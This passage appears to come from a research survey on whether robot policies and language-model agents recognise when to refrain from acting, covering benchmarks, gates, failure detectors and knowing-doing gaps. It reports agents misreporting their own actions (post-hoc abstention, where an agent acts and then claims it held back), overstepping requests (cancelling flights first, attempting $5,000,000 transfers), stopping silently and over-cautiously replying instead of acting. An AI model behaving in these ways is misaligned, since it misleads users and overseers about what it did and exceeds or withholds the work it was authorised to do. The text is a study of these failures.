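SmolVLA shows why completing no task is weak evidence of restraint. With an empty instruction, it seldom finished anything, but it touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes. Told to "do something", it touched nothing in 153 episodes, though its hand typically travelled 42 cm in those episodes. It was also the least capable of the six policies when given proper instructions. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026), a set of tests in which the instruction assumes something false about the scene, sets a sensible standard for refusal. A policy must do the task when the assumption is true and suppress the task behaviour when it is false.

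### Language picks the task but not whether to begin

The two GR00T policies responded to language, so they did not move simply because they ignore it. When Jang and colleagues gave them the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, they completed that task in 92.0 and 96.0 per cent of episodes. From the same states with an empty instruction, they completed it in only 3.0 and 5.0 per cent. The further-trained version completed the task from 179 starting states only when the instruction named it, and from one only when the instruction was empty.

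The researchers then gave these two policies instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red", which name objects in the kitchen but ask for actions the robot cannot perform. Neither policy held still in any of 400 episodes. The further-trained GR00T completed some ordinary kitchen task in 61.0 per cent of its episodes, and NVIDIA's did so in 73.0 per cent. Of the six policies, only the further-trained GR00T was given instructions about absent objects, such as "open the refrigerator door". It never held still and completed a task in 63.5 per cent of those episodes.

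So in these two policies, the instruction strongly affects which task the robot does but has no visible effect on whether it starts. The two share an architecture, and nobody has run the impossible instructions on the other four policies. All the evidence comes from one simulated kitchen layout. LIBERO-Goal was still the right suite, because its scene allows several tasks. If only one task were possible, the designers might have intended the robot to do it unasked.

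A robot should also hold back in some cases that these sentences don't cover. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) classifies the cases in which a robot should abstain, including a missing object, a physically impossible action, an ability the robot lacks, and contradictory requirements. It also includes what it calls a false premise, where the requested result already holds, as when someone asks a robot to turn on a stove that is already on. The robot may be able to turn the knob, but it doesn't need to.

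### Demonstrations without waiting

Jang and colleagues attribute the constant movement to the training data. A demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and developers often delete the steps where the robot stood still. A policy trained on the remaining steps has no examples in which waiting is correct.

One practical reason for deleting the pauses is that policies trained on them can fail to start. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained policies on a real low-cost arm to put a green ball in a basket. The person operating the arm typically waited about 2.8 seconds before moving, and these pauses made up 17.4 per cent of all recorded frames. Diffusion Policy, trained on the full recordings, hardly ever started. When Cowling cut the opening pauses from the same demonstrations and retrained it, the problem went away. SmolVLA, trained with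 the pauses left in, never started in 47 per cent of its episodes. Cowling also cites an earlier report that OpenVLA froze until its developers filtered out near-zero movements.

These arms had no good reason to wait. Each pause ended when the operator was ready, which no camera recorded, so the policy could learn only that an arm at rest tends to stay at rest. An arm that copies the pause sees the same image a moment later and pauses again. Restoring the deleted pauses would therefore not teach a policy when to wait. It could learn that only if the pauses coincided with something it can observe, such as the absence of a request.

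### Keeping the robot from starting

The simplest safeguard is a switch outside the policy that blocks all movement when there is no instruction. It would have prevented all 188 of π0.5's unrequested completions under the empty instruction. But the switch checks only whether any text has arrived, so it would have let through 180 completions under "do something" and 173 under "xxx". Jang and colleagues calculated these figures from their existing episodes, then tested three other remedies.

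The first was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of every instruction. It did not cause a non-start in any policy. It increased unrequested completions in three policies and cut SmolVLA's success with proper instructions from 75.5 to 1.0 per cent. The policies evidently treated the sentence as more text about what to do. The researchers tried only one wording, so a different one might do less damage, but nothing in the results suggests it would work.

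The second remedy was a *gate*, which exploits the fact that the policies respond to instructions. It works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, ask the policy for its planned movements $a_1,\dots,a_H$ under the given instruction.
2. Ask again with the same image and the same random noise but an empty instruction, which gives $a^{\varnothing}_1,\dots,a^{\varnothing}_H$.
3. Compute the average distance between the two plans, where $\sigma$ is how much each component of the movement normally varies:

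$$d=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\left\lVert\frac{a_k-a^{\varnothing}_k}{\sigma}\right\rVert$$

4. If $d$ is above a threshold $\tau$, let the policy run. Otherwise, hold the arm still for the whole episode.

The threshold $\tau$ is based on how much the policy's plans vary at random. For each of 50 starting states, the researchers sampled ten plans under the same instruction with different noise and measured the distance between every pair. They set $\tau$ at the 95th percentile of these 2,250 distances, so a larger distance between the two plans probably comes from the instruction.

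With an empty instruction, both plans are identical and $d$ is 0, so the gate always holds the arm still. Only "do something" and "xxx" really test whether the gate can recognise that there is no task. For the further-trained GR00T, $\tau$ was 1.179. The median distance was 0.227 for "do something", 0.175 for "xxx" and 2.670 for proper instructions, so the gate could easily separate proper instructions from the other two. The next table shows success with proper instructions, and how often the gate kept the arm still when there was no real task.

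| Policy | Success, no remedy | Success, prefix | Success, gate | Non-starts, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 73.5% | 66.0–100% |
| GR00T N1.7, further trained | 92.5% | 88.0% | 91.5% | 98.5–100% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's | 96.0% | 94.5% | 97.0% | 99.0–100% |
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 82.0% | 95.5% | 96.0–100% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 1.0% | 67.5% | 100% |

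With π0.5, the gate made both kinds of error. It let the robot start in 34.0 per cent of "xxx" episodes and 10.5 per cent of "do something" episodes, and most of these ended in a completed task. It also held the arm still for 22.0 per cent of proper instructions, mainly in three tasks. One was the task that π0.5 most often does without being asked. If someone requests what the robot would do anyway, the two plans are similar, so the gate holds the arm still as it would for an empty request.

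Jang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the gate detects whether an instruction changes the first movement rather than whether it is valid. If so, the gate would accept "eat the cream cheese" whenever that instruction changes the plan. They did not run the gate on impossible instructions, so its good results apply only to text that describes no task.

### Training a policy to hold still

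The third remedy changed the policy itself. Jang and colleagues trained GR00T further, giving each sample a 15 per cent chance of having its instruction replaced with an empty string, one of eight neutral sentences or a string of random letters. For those samples, the correct behaviour was to stay still. They ran this training three times with different random seeds. The further-trained GR00T in the tables is the control, trained with the same demonstrations and settings but no replaced instructions.

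In 1,800 episodes where the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx", the three new policies never completed a task and almost never touched anything. The control completed a task in 60.5 to 63.0 per cent of these episodes. Success with proper instructions stayed between 91.5 and 95.0 per cent. These results support the explanation based on training data, since the new policies differed from the control only in the added examples of waiting.

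The arms still did not reliably stay in place. Depending on the input, the first policy produced non-starts in 87.5 to 100 per cent of episodes, the second in 1.0 to 57.0 per cent and the third in 25.0 to 81.0 per cent. The policies output tiny movements that added up over 300 steps. The third policy's typical drift was 4.3 to 5.4 cm, so its score depends heavily on the researchers' 5 cm cutoff, and the absence of contact is the more reliable result.

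When an instruction named an absent object, all three policies started every time and completed some other task in 66 to 70 per cent of episodes, about the same as the control. This happened because the extra training paired every sentence that looked like a task with a demonstration in a scene where the robot could do it, and paired holding still only with text that didn't look like a task. The form of the sentence was therefore always enough to tell whether there was anything to do. A policy must compare the words with the image to recognise that "pick up the banana" is infeasible, and no training example required that.

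Other policies also seem to lack a special response to missing objects. Jiang and colleagues used the intermediate layers of four policies to read what movements they were preparing. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene changed these movements less than naming a different object that was, and a random sentence changed them most.

A better training set would pair the same instruction with holding still when the scene has no banana and with reaching when it has one. In *RationalVLA* (2025), a language model reads the instruction and the current image, and it can send a rejection signal to the part that controls the arm. The decision to refuse is therefore a separate output from the movement, much like the classifiers that some systems train to learn a skill's initiation set.

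### Stopping in the middle of a task

A robot also has to know when to stop. *DeRail* (2026) fine-tuned a policy on the instruction "remain still" and then gave it that instruction partway through another task. The policy often failed to stop. If the gripper was already close to an object, the policy tended to go on and grasp the object.

Switching to a new task is also harder midway through the old one. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 completed the new task in 90.0 per cent of trials when the instruction changed after 10 steps, but in only 34.4 per cent when it changed after 25. The experimenters discarded any unexecuted movements at the switch, so leftover plans did not cause the drop. Demonstrators almost never stopped once the hand was near a bowl, which makes that position a strong cue for grasping the bowl. Similarly, in Jang and colleagues' further-trained GR00T, only 11.1 per cent of plans for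 different instructions were too alike for the gate to tell apart at the first step, but 94.6 per cent were by step 75. The gate therefore decides only once, at the start.

The new instruction often still has some influence. To amplify it, *DeRail* asks the policy for its movement $a_{\text{new}}$ under the new instruction and its movement $a_{\text{old}}$ under an interfering one, and carries out

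$$a=a_{\text{new}}+w\,(a_{\text{new}}-a_{\text{old}})$$

The weight $w$ increases as the hand gets closer to the path that demonstrators took for the interfering task. In another simulated test, where the instruction changed after 15 to 21 steps, the method raised π0.5's success rate from 5.8 to 54.6 per cent. The method helps a robot change course, but only after someone gives it a new instruction.

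### Detectors that watch for failure

A robot could instead stop when a task is going wrong. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to detect failures from the activations of a VLA policy's last layer while the robot works. At each step $t$, the network is trained to output a score $s_t$ that is higher in runs that fail. The training data come from many runs of each policy, and each run is labelled only as a success or a failure, so no one has to mark when it went wrong.

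A method called *conformal prediction* turns the score into an alarm. The developers take a set of successful runs and compute the average score $\mu_t$ at each step. They then choose a margin $h_t$ so that a new successful run will stay below

$$\delta_t=\mu_t+h_t$$

from start to finish with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, at most one successful run in ten should set off a false alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the detector catches, and it holds only if the new runs resemble those used to set the margin.

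In simulation, the detector's two versions averaged ROC-AUCs of 77 and 78 per cent on tasks they had not been trained on, compared with 50 for guessing. Scores based on the probabilities the policy assigned to its own actions did much worse, averaging between 54 and 62. The policy's activations evidently contain information about failure that its action probabilities do not. On a real arm, alarms went off after the robot had frozen or an object had slipped from its gripper.

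The detector also becomes less reliable when the surroundings change. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a real robot with clutter, new objects, different lighting and new tasks. For π0, the detector's average F1 score was 0.41, whereas an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73 because so many runs failed. Training the detector and setting its threshold partly on deliberately disturbed runs raised its score to 0.54, still below the constant alarm's. For π0-FAST, the same changes raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the constant alarm's 0.77. Like a policy, a detector can learn proxy cues, and its statistical guarantee no longer holds under these shifts, when it is most needed.

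### Abstaining before a risky movement

Some systems generate several candidate movements and carry out the one that a scoring program rates highest, even if all of them are bad. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) adds a predictor that estimates, before each movement, the risk that the chosen candidate will press on something too hard. The robot abstains if that risk is above a threshold. How much force counts as too hard depends on the task and is based on the forces in expert demonstrations.

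They set the threshold on a separate set of $n$ decisions with known outcomes. Among these, the number $m$ of decisions that the robot would carry out and that are unsafe must satisfy

$$\frac{m}{n}\le\varepsilon-\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With $n=375$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the threshold may let through at most 17 unsafe movements. In simulation, abstention reduced the unsafe share of movements carried out from 8.6 to 3.1 per cent, while the robot still acted on 80 per cent of decisions. Singh and colleagues claim to guarantee that at most 5 per cent of the movements carried out are unsafe, but their rule divides the number of unsafe movements by all decisions, including those on which the robot abstains. If the robot acts on 80 per cent of decisions, the rule allows up to 6.25 per cent of the movements carried out to be unsafe.

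The predictor worked less well on new tasks. When it was trained on seven tasks and tested on the other three, it allowed median rates of 5.2 per cent for tomato sauce, 5.7 for milk and 9.4 for ketchup. Singh and colleagues count the bound as met for the first two, although both medians are slightly above 5 per cent. This was a hard test, because these three tasks had caused most of the problems even when the predictor had trained on them.

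### Whether the policy knows what its detector knows

Singh and colleagues' result is evidence that the policy lacks this knowledge in a usable form. Their predictor uses a separate vision network to process the scene and also receives the identity of the task. The two signals from the policy itself, its confidence and the disagreement between its candidates, had almost no correlation with unsafe movements. They mostly measured the random noise added to create the candidates. When the variety came from the policy's own randomness instead, the correlations strengthened to about −0.2, compared with −0.4 for the predictor. So the policy's outputs contain some information about danger, but much less than a separate model can get from the camera.

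*SAFE* offers better evidence that the policy itself detects failure, because the detector uses only the policy's activations. But the developers supplied the labels that define failure and the score threshold for stopping. In some of the paper's examples, a policy misses its grasp, the detector's score rises, and the arm carries on to "place" an object it isn't holding. The network contains information about the failure, but the arm acts as if it didn't, as when Leela's network finds a winning sacrifice but plays a quiet move. To test whether the policy uses this information at all, an experimenter could push its activations towards the region typical of failed runs and see whether the arm backs off or tries the grasp again.

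Someone deploying a robot may not care which component detects that it shouldn't act, as long as the arm stops. What the detector was trained to recognise matters more. SAFE's detector learned to recognise failed attempts at an assigned task, and BOKBO's predictor learned to recognise excessive force. When π0.5 gets no instruction but still sets the bowl neatly on the plate, the grasp succeeds and the force may be normal, so neither detector has learned to flag the action.

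## Language-model agents that should hold back

A software agent can also carry out an action flawlessly that it should have left alone, such as cancelling a flight when no replacement is available. Many such agents run on a large language model, a network trained to continue text. By itself, the model can only write. A surrounding program turns it into an agent as follows:

1. The program gives the model the user's request and a list of *tools*, with a description of each tool and the inputs it needs.
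2. The model writes either a reply to the user or a tool call, for example one that cancels a particular booking.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text.
4. The model continues from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until it replies to the user.

The language model is the policy here. It maps the text so far to a tool call or a reply.

Earlier research on abstention in language models mostly tested whether they decline questions that have no answer. A wrong answer has no effect until someone relies on it, but a tool call can directly delete a file or send money, and admitting the mistake later does not undo it. An agent may also need to make several harmless calls before it can tell whether a potentially harmful one would be a mistake, so it has to decide again after each result whether to proceed. However, restraint is easier to verify in an agent, because the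 log lists every tool it ran.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In the first task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The second changes one detail of the request, the environment or the tools, so that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. In one pair, for example, the agent must confirm that a legal draft is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing on it. In the task where it should abstain, the file is labelled 2024 but the official registry lists 2025.

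In half of the pairs, the task is to change something, for example by sending an email. For these, a program checks the log for the critical action, and a second language model judges the agent's final reply. To pass when it should abstain, the agent must withhold the action and say that it is doing so. Stopping silently counts as a failure, because the user would not know that anything was wrong. In the other pairs, the task is only to produce a report or an analysis, so the second model's verdict alone determines whether the agent passes.

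The main score is *paired accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the agent gets both halves right. An agent that always acts fails every should-abstain task, and one that always refuses fails every should-act task, so both score zero. An agent that ignores the details and acts at random with probability $p$ gets both halves right with probability

$$p(1-p)\le\tfrac14$$

Each of 17 models attempted every task once. Paired accuracy ranged from 33.0 per cent for GPT-4o to 59.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same as Gemini, but the two made different mistakes.

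| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should abstain | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. Within a model, passing one half of a pair correlated with passing the other at −0.10 on average. The averages in the table fit this, since independent halves would give a paired accuracy of about 0.806 × 0.591, or 48 per cent.

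The conclusion needs some care because the should-act score measures whether the agent took the required action, not how well it did the whole job. A more cautious agent will tend to score lower on the should-act cases and higher on the cases where it should hold back, even if its understanding is the same. That alone could produce a weak or negative correlation. The result does show that an agent's success at a task does not guarantee that it will notice a reason not to do it.

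### Which reasons agents miss

The pairs cover eight kinds of reason for holding back. For five of them, the agent could recognise the problem from the request and the tool descriptions. For the other three, it had to discover the problem while working. The kind of reason predicted how hard the tasks were, but when the problem could be recognised did not.

| Reason to hold back | Examples | Average paired accuracy |
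|---|---|---|
| The tools cannot do the job | A tool is missing or fails | 61% |
| The consequences are out of proportion | The stakes are high, or a risk emerges during the work | 46% |
| Information is missing, ambiguous or conflicting | A detail is absent, or two records disagree | 40% |
| The request contradicts itself | Two constraints cannot both hold | 33% |

The first row covers infeasible actions, where the agent often gets an error message or has no suitable tool to call. In most of the other cases, the agent can carry out the action, but the request or the evidence does not justify it. These agents were better at recognising infeasible actions than unjustified ones.

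Agents were also no more careful when an action would change something. The judge counted 63.0 per cent of replies as refusals in the should-abstain tasks that involved such an action, and 62.0 per cent in those that asked only for information. When the problem emerged during the work, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool had returned evidence of it. The agent had that evidence in its input but may not have understood it.

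### Acting first and objecting afterwards

In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and book another, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight and only then pointed out the contradiction. Cancelling was feasible and the user had asked for it, but it was appropriate only as part of a switch to another flight. The models could have checked the new booking first with no downside.

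Liu and colleagues call it *post-hoc abstention* when an agent carries out the critical action and then claims to have held back. This happened in 115 runs, 2.6 per cent of those in which the agent should have abstained. In another 19.7 per cent, the agent went ahead without objecting, and in 17.8 per cent it withheld the action without explaining why. Post-hoc abstention is the rarest failure but perhaps the most misleading, since a user who reads only the reply would think the agent had not acted. It was more common in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, at 10.1 and 8.6 per cent of the should-abstain runs on tasks that change something.

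In some larger near misses, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 when they should have abstained. The transfers failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

Liu and colleagues describe two studies that appeared at about the same time. Han Luo, Bingbing Wen and Lucy Lu Wang made some tasks impossible in existing shopping, computer-terminal and question-answering tests, and measured how quickly agents stopped. Victor Ojewale and Suresh Venkatasubramanian proposed a checkpoint that blocks a tool call if the request is underspecified, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority. The checkpoint is outside the model, like the gate that Jang and colleagues tested on robot policies.

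A newer model, GPT-6.1, sometimes makes the opposite error and replies when it should act. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested it on single decisions taken from customer-service conversations. When the right step was a tool call, typically to make a change the customer had just confirmed, GPT-6.1 wrote another reply in 16.7 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 to 7.0 per cent for four faster models. It was more accurate than those four when the right step was to reply. The scoring counts even a harmless extra check as an error, so these results are evidence of caution more than of poor judgement.

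### Working out the right choice and making another

An agent that ignores evidence it has received may have a knowing-doing gap, as Leela's network did in chess. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using a task with an exact rule for the right action.

The task is a *multi-armed bandit*, named after a row of slot machines. The model sees several coloured buttons, each of which pays a random reward around its own fixed average. It has 50 presses to collect as much as possible, so it must balance pressing the best button found so far against trying others that may be better. The *upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) rule strikes this balance by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each button's average reward. In the form used in the paper's worked examples, the value of button $a$ is

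$$\text{UCB}(a)=\bar r_a+\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is its average reward so far and $n_a$ is the number of times it has been pressed. The rule always chooses the button with the highest value, and an untried button counts as infinite.

Suppose the model has pressed green, red and blue once each and received 1.41, 0.45 and −1.91. Their values are 2.41, 1.45 and −0.91. Yellow and orange are untried, so the rule chooses one of them, whereas a *greedy* player presses green again.

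Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to write out the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, compute the values and act on them. They counted a rationale as correct if the right button had the highest computed value, and 87 per cent were correct. Yet after a correct rationale, the model chose the right button only 21 per cent of the time and made the greedy choice 58 per cent of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64).

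Under their definitions, the greedy choice and the right choice differ only while some button is still untried, so the gap is mostly a failure to try new buttons. The model wrote that an untried button had the highest value, then pressed a familiar one. The same model came close to the UCB rule's performance when the experimenters made it try every button once at the start, which is consistent with this explanation. These results are good evidence that the model has a strong habit of pressing familiar buttons, but they don't show that it generally fails to act on its own conclusions.

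The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models in the family, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on their own rationales and actions. After training, both models fell less far short of the best possible reward, and the 2-billion model tried 12 per cent more of the buttons. Adding a bonus of 1 during training for each new button tried raised the share of buttons tried from about 50 to 70 per cent. Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. Their evidence is indirect, because they had measured the gap on the 27-billion model, which they did not train this way.

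### A reference policy with no extra information

Most tasks have no simple rule that identifies the right action, but researchers can compare an agent's results with those of a very good reference policy. If that policy has information the agent lacks, the agent could do worse either because it didn't know enough or because it failed to act on what it knew. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) introduces a task in which the reference policy receives the same observations as the agent.

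The agent manages the stock of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions affect its costs: demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of a canal. The agent sees only weekly symptoms of these, such as the time ships wait for a berth. Each week it must write down its assessment of the situation and place an order. Its actions never affect the hidden conditions, so every policy can face the same sequence of events.

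From the same weekly symptoms, the reference policy calculates the probability of each hidden condition. It then simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a small menu of actions in each, and takes the cheapest. At the other extreme, a simple rule ignores all symptoms and orders enough each week to bring the stock up to a fixed level. A skill score places the agent between the two:

$$\text{skill}=\frac{C_{\text{simple}}-C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple}}-C_{\text{reference}}}$$

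In one run, the simple rule cost 9,101 dollars, the reference policy cost 6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 cost 8,539. Claude saved 562 dollars relative to the simple rule and the reference policy saved 2,169, so Claude's score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means that the agent would have done better by ignoring the symptoms.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Runs cheaper than the simple rule | Correctly diagnosed weeks in which stock ran out |
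|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% |

The models identified hidden problems about equally often, usually in the week the problems began, but their costs differed greatly. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models failed mainly in acting on a diagnosis. They acknowledge that the last column is weaker evidence for this. Every model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it had diagnosed a problem than in weeks when it had missed one, probably because severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to exhaust stock.

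The models failed by holding back as well as by doing too much. During a long port blockage, Claude detected the congestion, stopped ordering by sea and had no stock for four weeks. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared. DeepSeek correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure, but it locked in freight prices for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered far more than it could sell. The costs of these decisions continued after the canal reopened.

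An agent can identify a problem and still lack information it needs to respond well. Claude explained that it already had 104 units in transit, although many were stuck behind the blockage it had diagnosed. It seems to have misjudged when the ships would arrive, which is a fault in its information. Deb and Krishnan also disclose that the reference policy knows the true probabilities that a problem will start, continue or end, while the agents get only a description in words. The detection score doesn't penalize false alarms, so an agent that suspected a problem every week would score well. The shortfall in skill therefore probably still includes some missing information, though much less than it would in a comparison with an all-knowing policy.

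### Asking about the facts separately

Li and colleagues test for missing information with direct questions. They freeze an agent's situation, ask a model to choose the next action from a list, and ask it factual questions about the situation, such as whether the last action succeeded or what the agent is carrying. Each input contains only one question and none of the model's other answers. They gave 19,663 such situations to GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, and to 17 fast systems that score the listed options without generating text.

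The six most accurate of the fast and reasoning systems had answered every factual question about the situation correctly in 73 to 85 per cent of the cases where they chose a wrong action. Li and colleagues take this to mean that when strong models act wrongly, they have usually read the situation correctly but chosen badly. The table includes JEV, a commercial fast model, and Gemma-4-31B, the most accurate fast system.

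| System | All facts right | Share of wrong actions with all facts right | Wrong action when all facts right | Wrong action when a fact was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 83.3% | 73.1% | 20.8% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.8% | 80.9% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-6.1 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 10.5% | 29.9% |

The headline figure partly reflects how rarely GPT-6.1 misread the facts. It got every fact right in 94.3 per cent of situations, so about 94 per cent of its wrong actions would follow a correct reading even if misreading had no effect on its actions. The real share is lower because misreading nearly triples its error rate. The researchers also calculated the exact consequences of its remaining errors and found that the chosen action was in fact among the best in 34 to 96 per cent of these cases, depending on the simulator.

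The questions may also have missed something that mattered. Li and colleagues give a test for this. Let $S$ be all the situations that share the same correct answers, and $G(s)$ the set of right actions in situation $s$. The questions are sufficient only if some action is right in every one of them:

$$\bigcap_{s\in S}G(s)\neq\varnothing$$

For the robot at the door, a question about the lock alone fails this test. If the door is unlocked, the robot should pull when someone has asked for it to be opened and wait when nobody has. The correct answer about the lock is the same in both cases, so a robot could answer perfectly and still lack the information it needs to decide whether to pull.

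They therefore generated 1,200 situations in which the questions were sufficient. Each had an ordered list of rules, with the instruction to apply the first one whose condition was true. JEV answered almost every question about the conditions correctly, and chose perfectly when given only a list of the facts. When it had to find the same facts in a record of past events, its accuracy fell to 79.1 per cent. Adding its own earlier answers to the record raised this to 96.8 per cent. JEV could read the facts and apply the rules, but often failed to do both at once. In about half of its errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one whose condition was also true. In most of the others, it followed a true fact that none of the rules mentioned.

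GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 92.8 per cent of these situations, and it had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors. So when the questions covered everything the decision required, most of the reasoning model's errors were misreadings of the situation, which is the opposite of the headline result.

In household tasks, adding the relevant facts raised JEV's accuracy by only 5.3 percentage points, whereas telling it the next sub-goal, such as "fetch the object", raised it by 16.3. When asked for the sub-goal directly, JEV was right only two-thirds of the time. It evidently often lacked information about what to do next, even when it had the facts about the room.

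### Comparing actions with decoded beliefs

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the information in the network's activations instead. Their agent, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, moves through a small grid drawn in text, where it must collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Probes trained on its activations estimate where it is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. These estimates give each state a probability $q(s)$, which the researchers call the agent's belief. They also fit a value $g$ to each state, chosen to best predict the agent's choices.

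If $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, the belief-action gap is

$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

This is how much better the best action would be than the one taken, judged by the decoded belief and the fitted values, and it is meant to capture misused information. A second quantity, $I$, measures how much the agent could gain by knowing its exact state before choosing, and is meant to capture missing information.

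When the agent reasoned before acting, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, while $I$ rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The probes also became less accurate, identifying the agent's exact location in 34.8 per cent of new states before reasoning and 13.1 per cent after it. The agent's actions therefore fitted its decoded belief better, even though that belief had become vaguer.

The fitted values are a weak point in this argument. They predicted only 29.2 per cent of the agent's actions in new states before reasoning, hardly better than guessing among four directions, and 45.2 per cent after reasoning. A poor fit makes actions look inconsistent with the values, so the better fit after reasoning may explain part of the fall in the gap.

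The agent walked into a wall on three moves, even though the model correctly reported each time, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. These cases show the gap between what the model reports and how the agent acts most clearly, but there are only three, and the researchers picked them from the failures, so they don't show how common the gap is.

### Where the studies disagree

Supplying the right information in a convenient form fixed most of JEV's errors in the rule-list situations. It did not fix Gemma2's errors in the bandit task, where the model had just written out the correct values itself. The models differ in age and type, but the tasks differ too. Trying an unknown button means giving up one that has given high rewards, and Gemma2 strongly tended to choose the familiar one. In the rule-list situations, JEV had no such habit to overcome, and the difficulty was in gathering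 scattered facts. "Knowing-doing gap" seems to cover at least two faults, failing to bring information together and failing to act on a conclusion that goes against a habit.

The studies also set different standards for what counts as information. Deb and Krishnan count a model as informed if it names the problem, and Li and colleagues do so if it answers every question they ask. Okcu and colleagues count whatever a probe can extract as information. Under a stricter standard, more failures count as missing information. If the importer's agents had also had to state how long the port would stay blocked, some of their failures to act might have turned out to be wrong forecasts.

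### Whether the written reasons produce the action

Miles Turpin, Tamera Lanham and their colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's written reasoning does not always describe the process that leads to its action. When it doesn't, correct reasoning followed by a wrong action does not show that the model acted against what it knew.

Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a direction at once. Its preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text clearly announced a choice, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically 523 tokens before the announcement. The announcement therefore usually comes too late to settle the choice.

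The reasoning as a whole still matters. The model's preferred direction changed six times on average before settling. When the researchers gave the model one situation together with reasoning copied from another, it mostly favoured the action that went with the copied reasoning. When they inserted a sentence saying the model's second-choice direction was correct, the model switched to that direction in every case where it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

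These edits show that the text can steer the action, but the inserted sentence explicitly stated which way to go. A model may follow such a sentence and still fail to use a statement of fact, such as "the cell on the left is a wall". A more precise test would change only the fact and check whether the action changes to match.

The objection affects some claims more than others. In the bandit task, the model chose a button after writing its rationale, so the values it had computed were already in its input. The right answer was available to whatever process chose the button, but it usually didn't determine the choice. The model failed to use available information, as did the robot policies that encoded the name of the requested object but fetched another. This is not evidence that the model held a conviction and overrode it. The importer's agents are a harder case, because a short explanation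 may leave out considerations that affected the order. Deb and Krishnan therefore treat the explanation as a lower bound on what the model knows.

Li and colleagues don't rely on written reasons, and one of their experiments comes close to the test that changes only a fact. They edited a single field in a customer's record so that company policy now required a different tool call. Four strong, fast systems, including JEV and Gemma-4-31B, answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but in 83 matched cases they switched to a different call only 22 to 57 per cent of the time. Another system, Eikos-27B, switched in 72 per cent and never changed its call after an irrelevant edit. The cause could still lie in how the systems read the record, because a system may extract a fact when asked about it directly but not when choosing an action. Even so, most of these systems often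 acted as if the old record still held, although the change was in their input.

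## Which kinds of training make the right condition carry over

Testing a finished policy can show which cue it follows, but not which part of its training caused this. To find out, researchers keep the task the same, change the training and compare the resulting policies.

### More levels, and different ones

In 2019, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CoinRun to measure how many levels an agent must train on before it plays new ones as well as old ones. A year later they released Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels in most of the games, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

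Language models also benefit from variety in their training tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) cites evidence that their performance on new tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks. If so, going from 100 tasks to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

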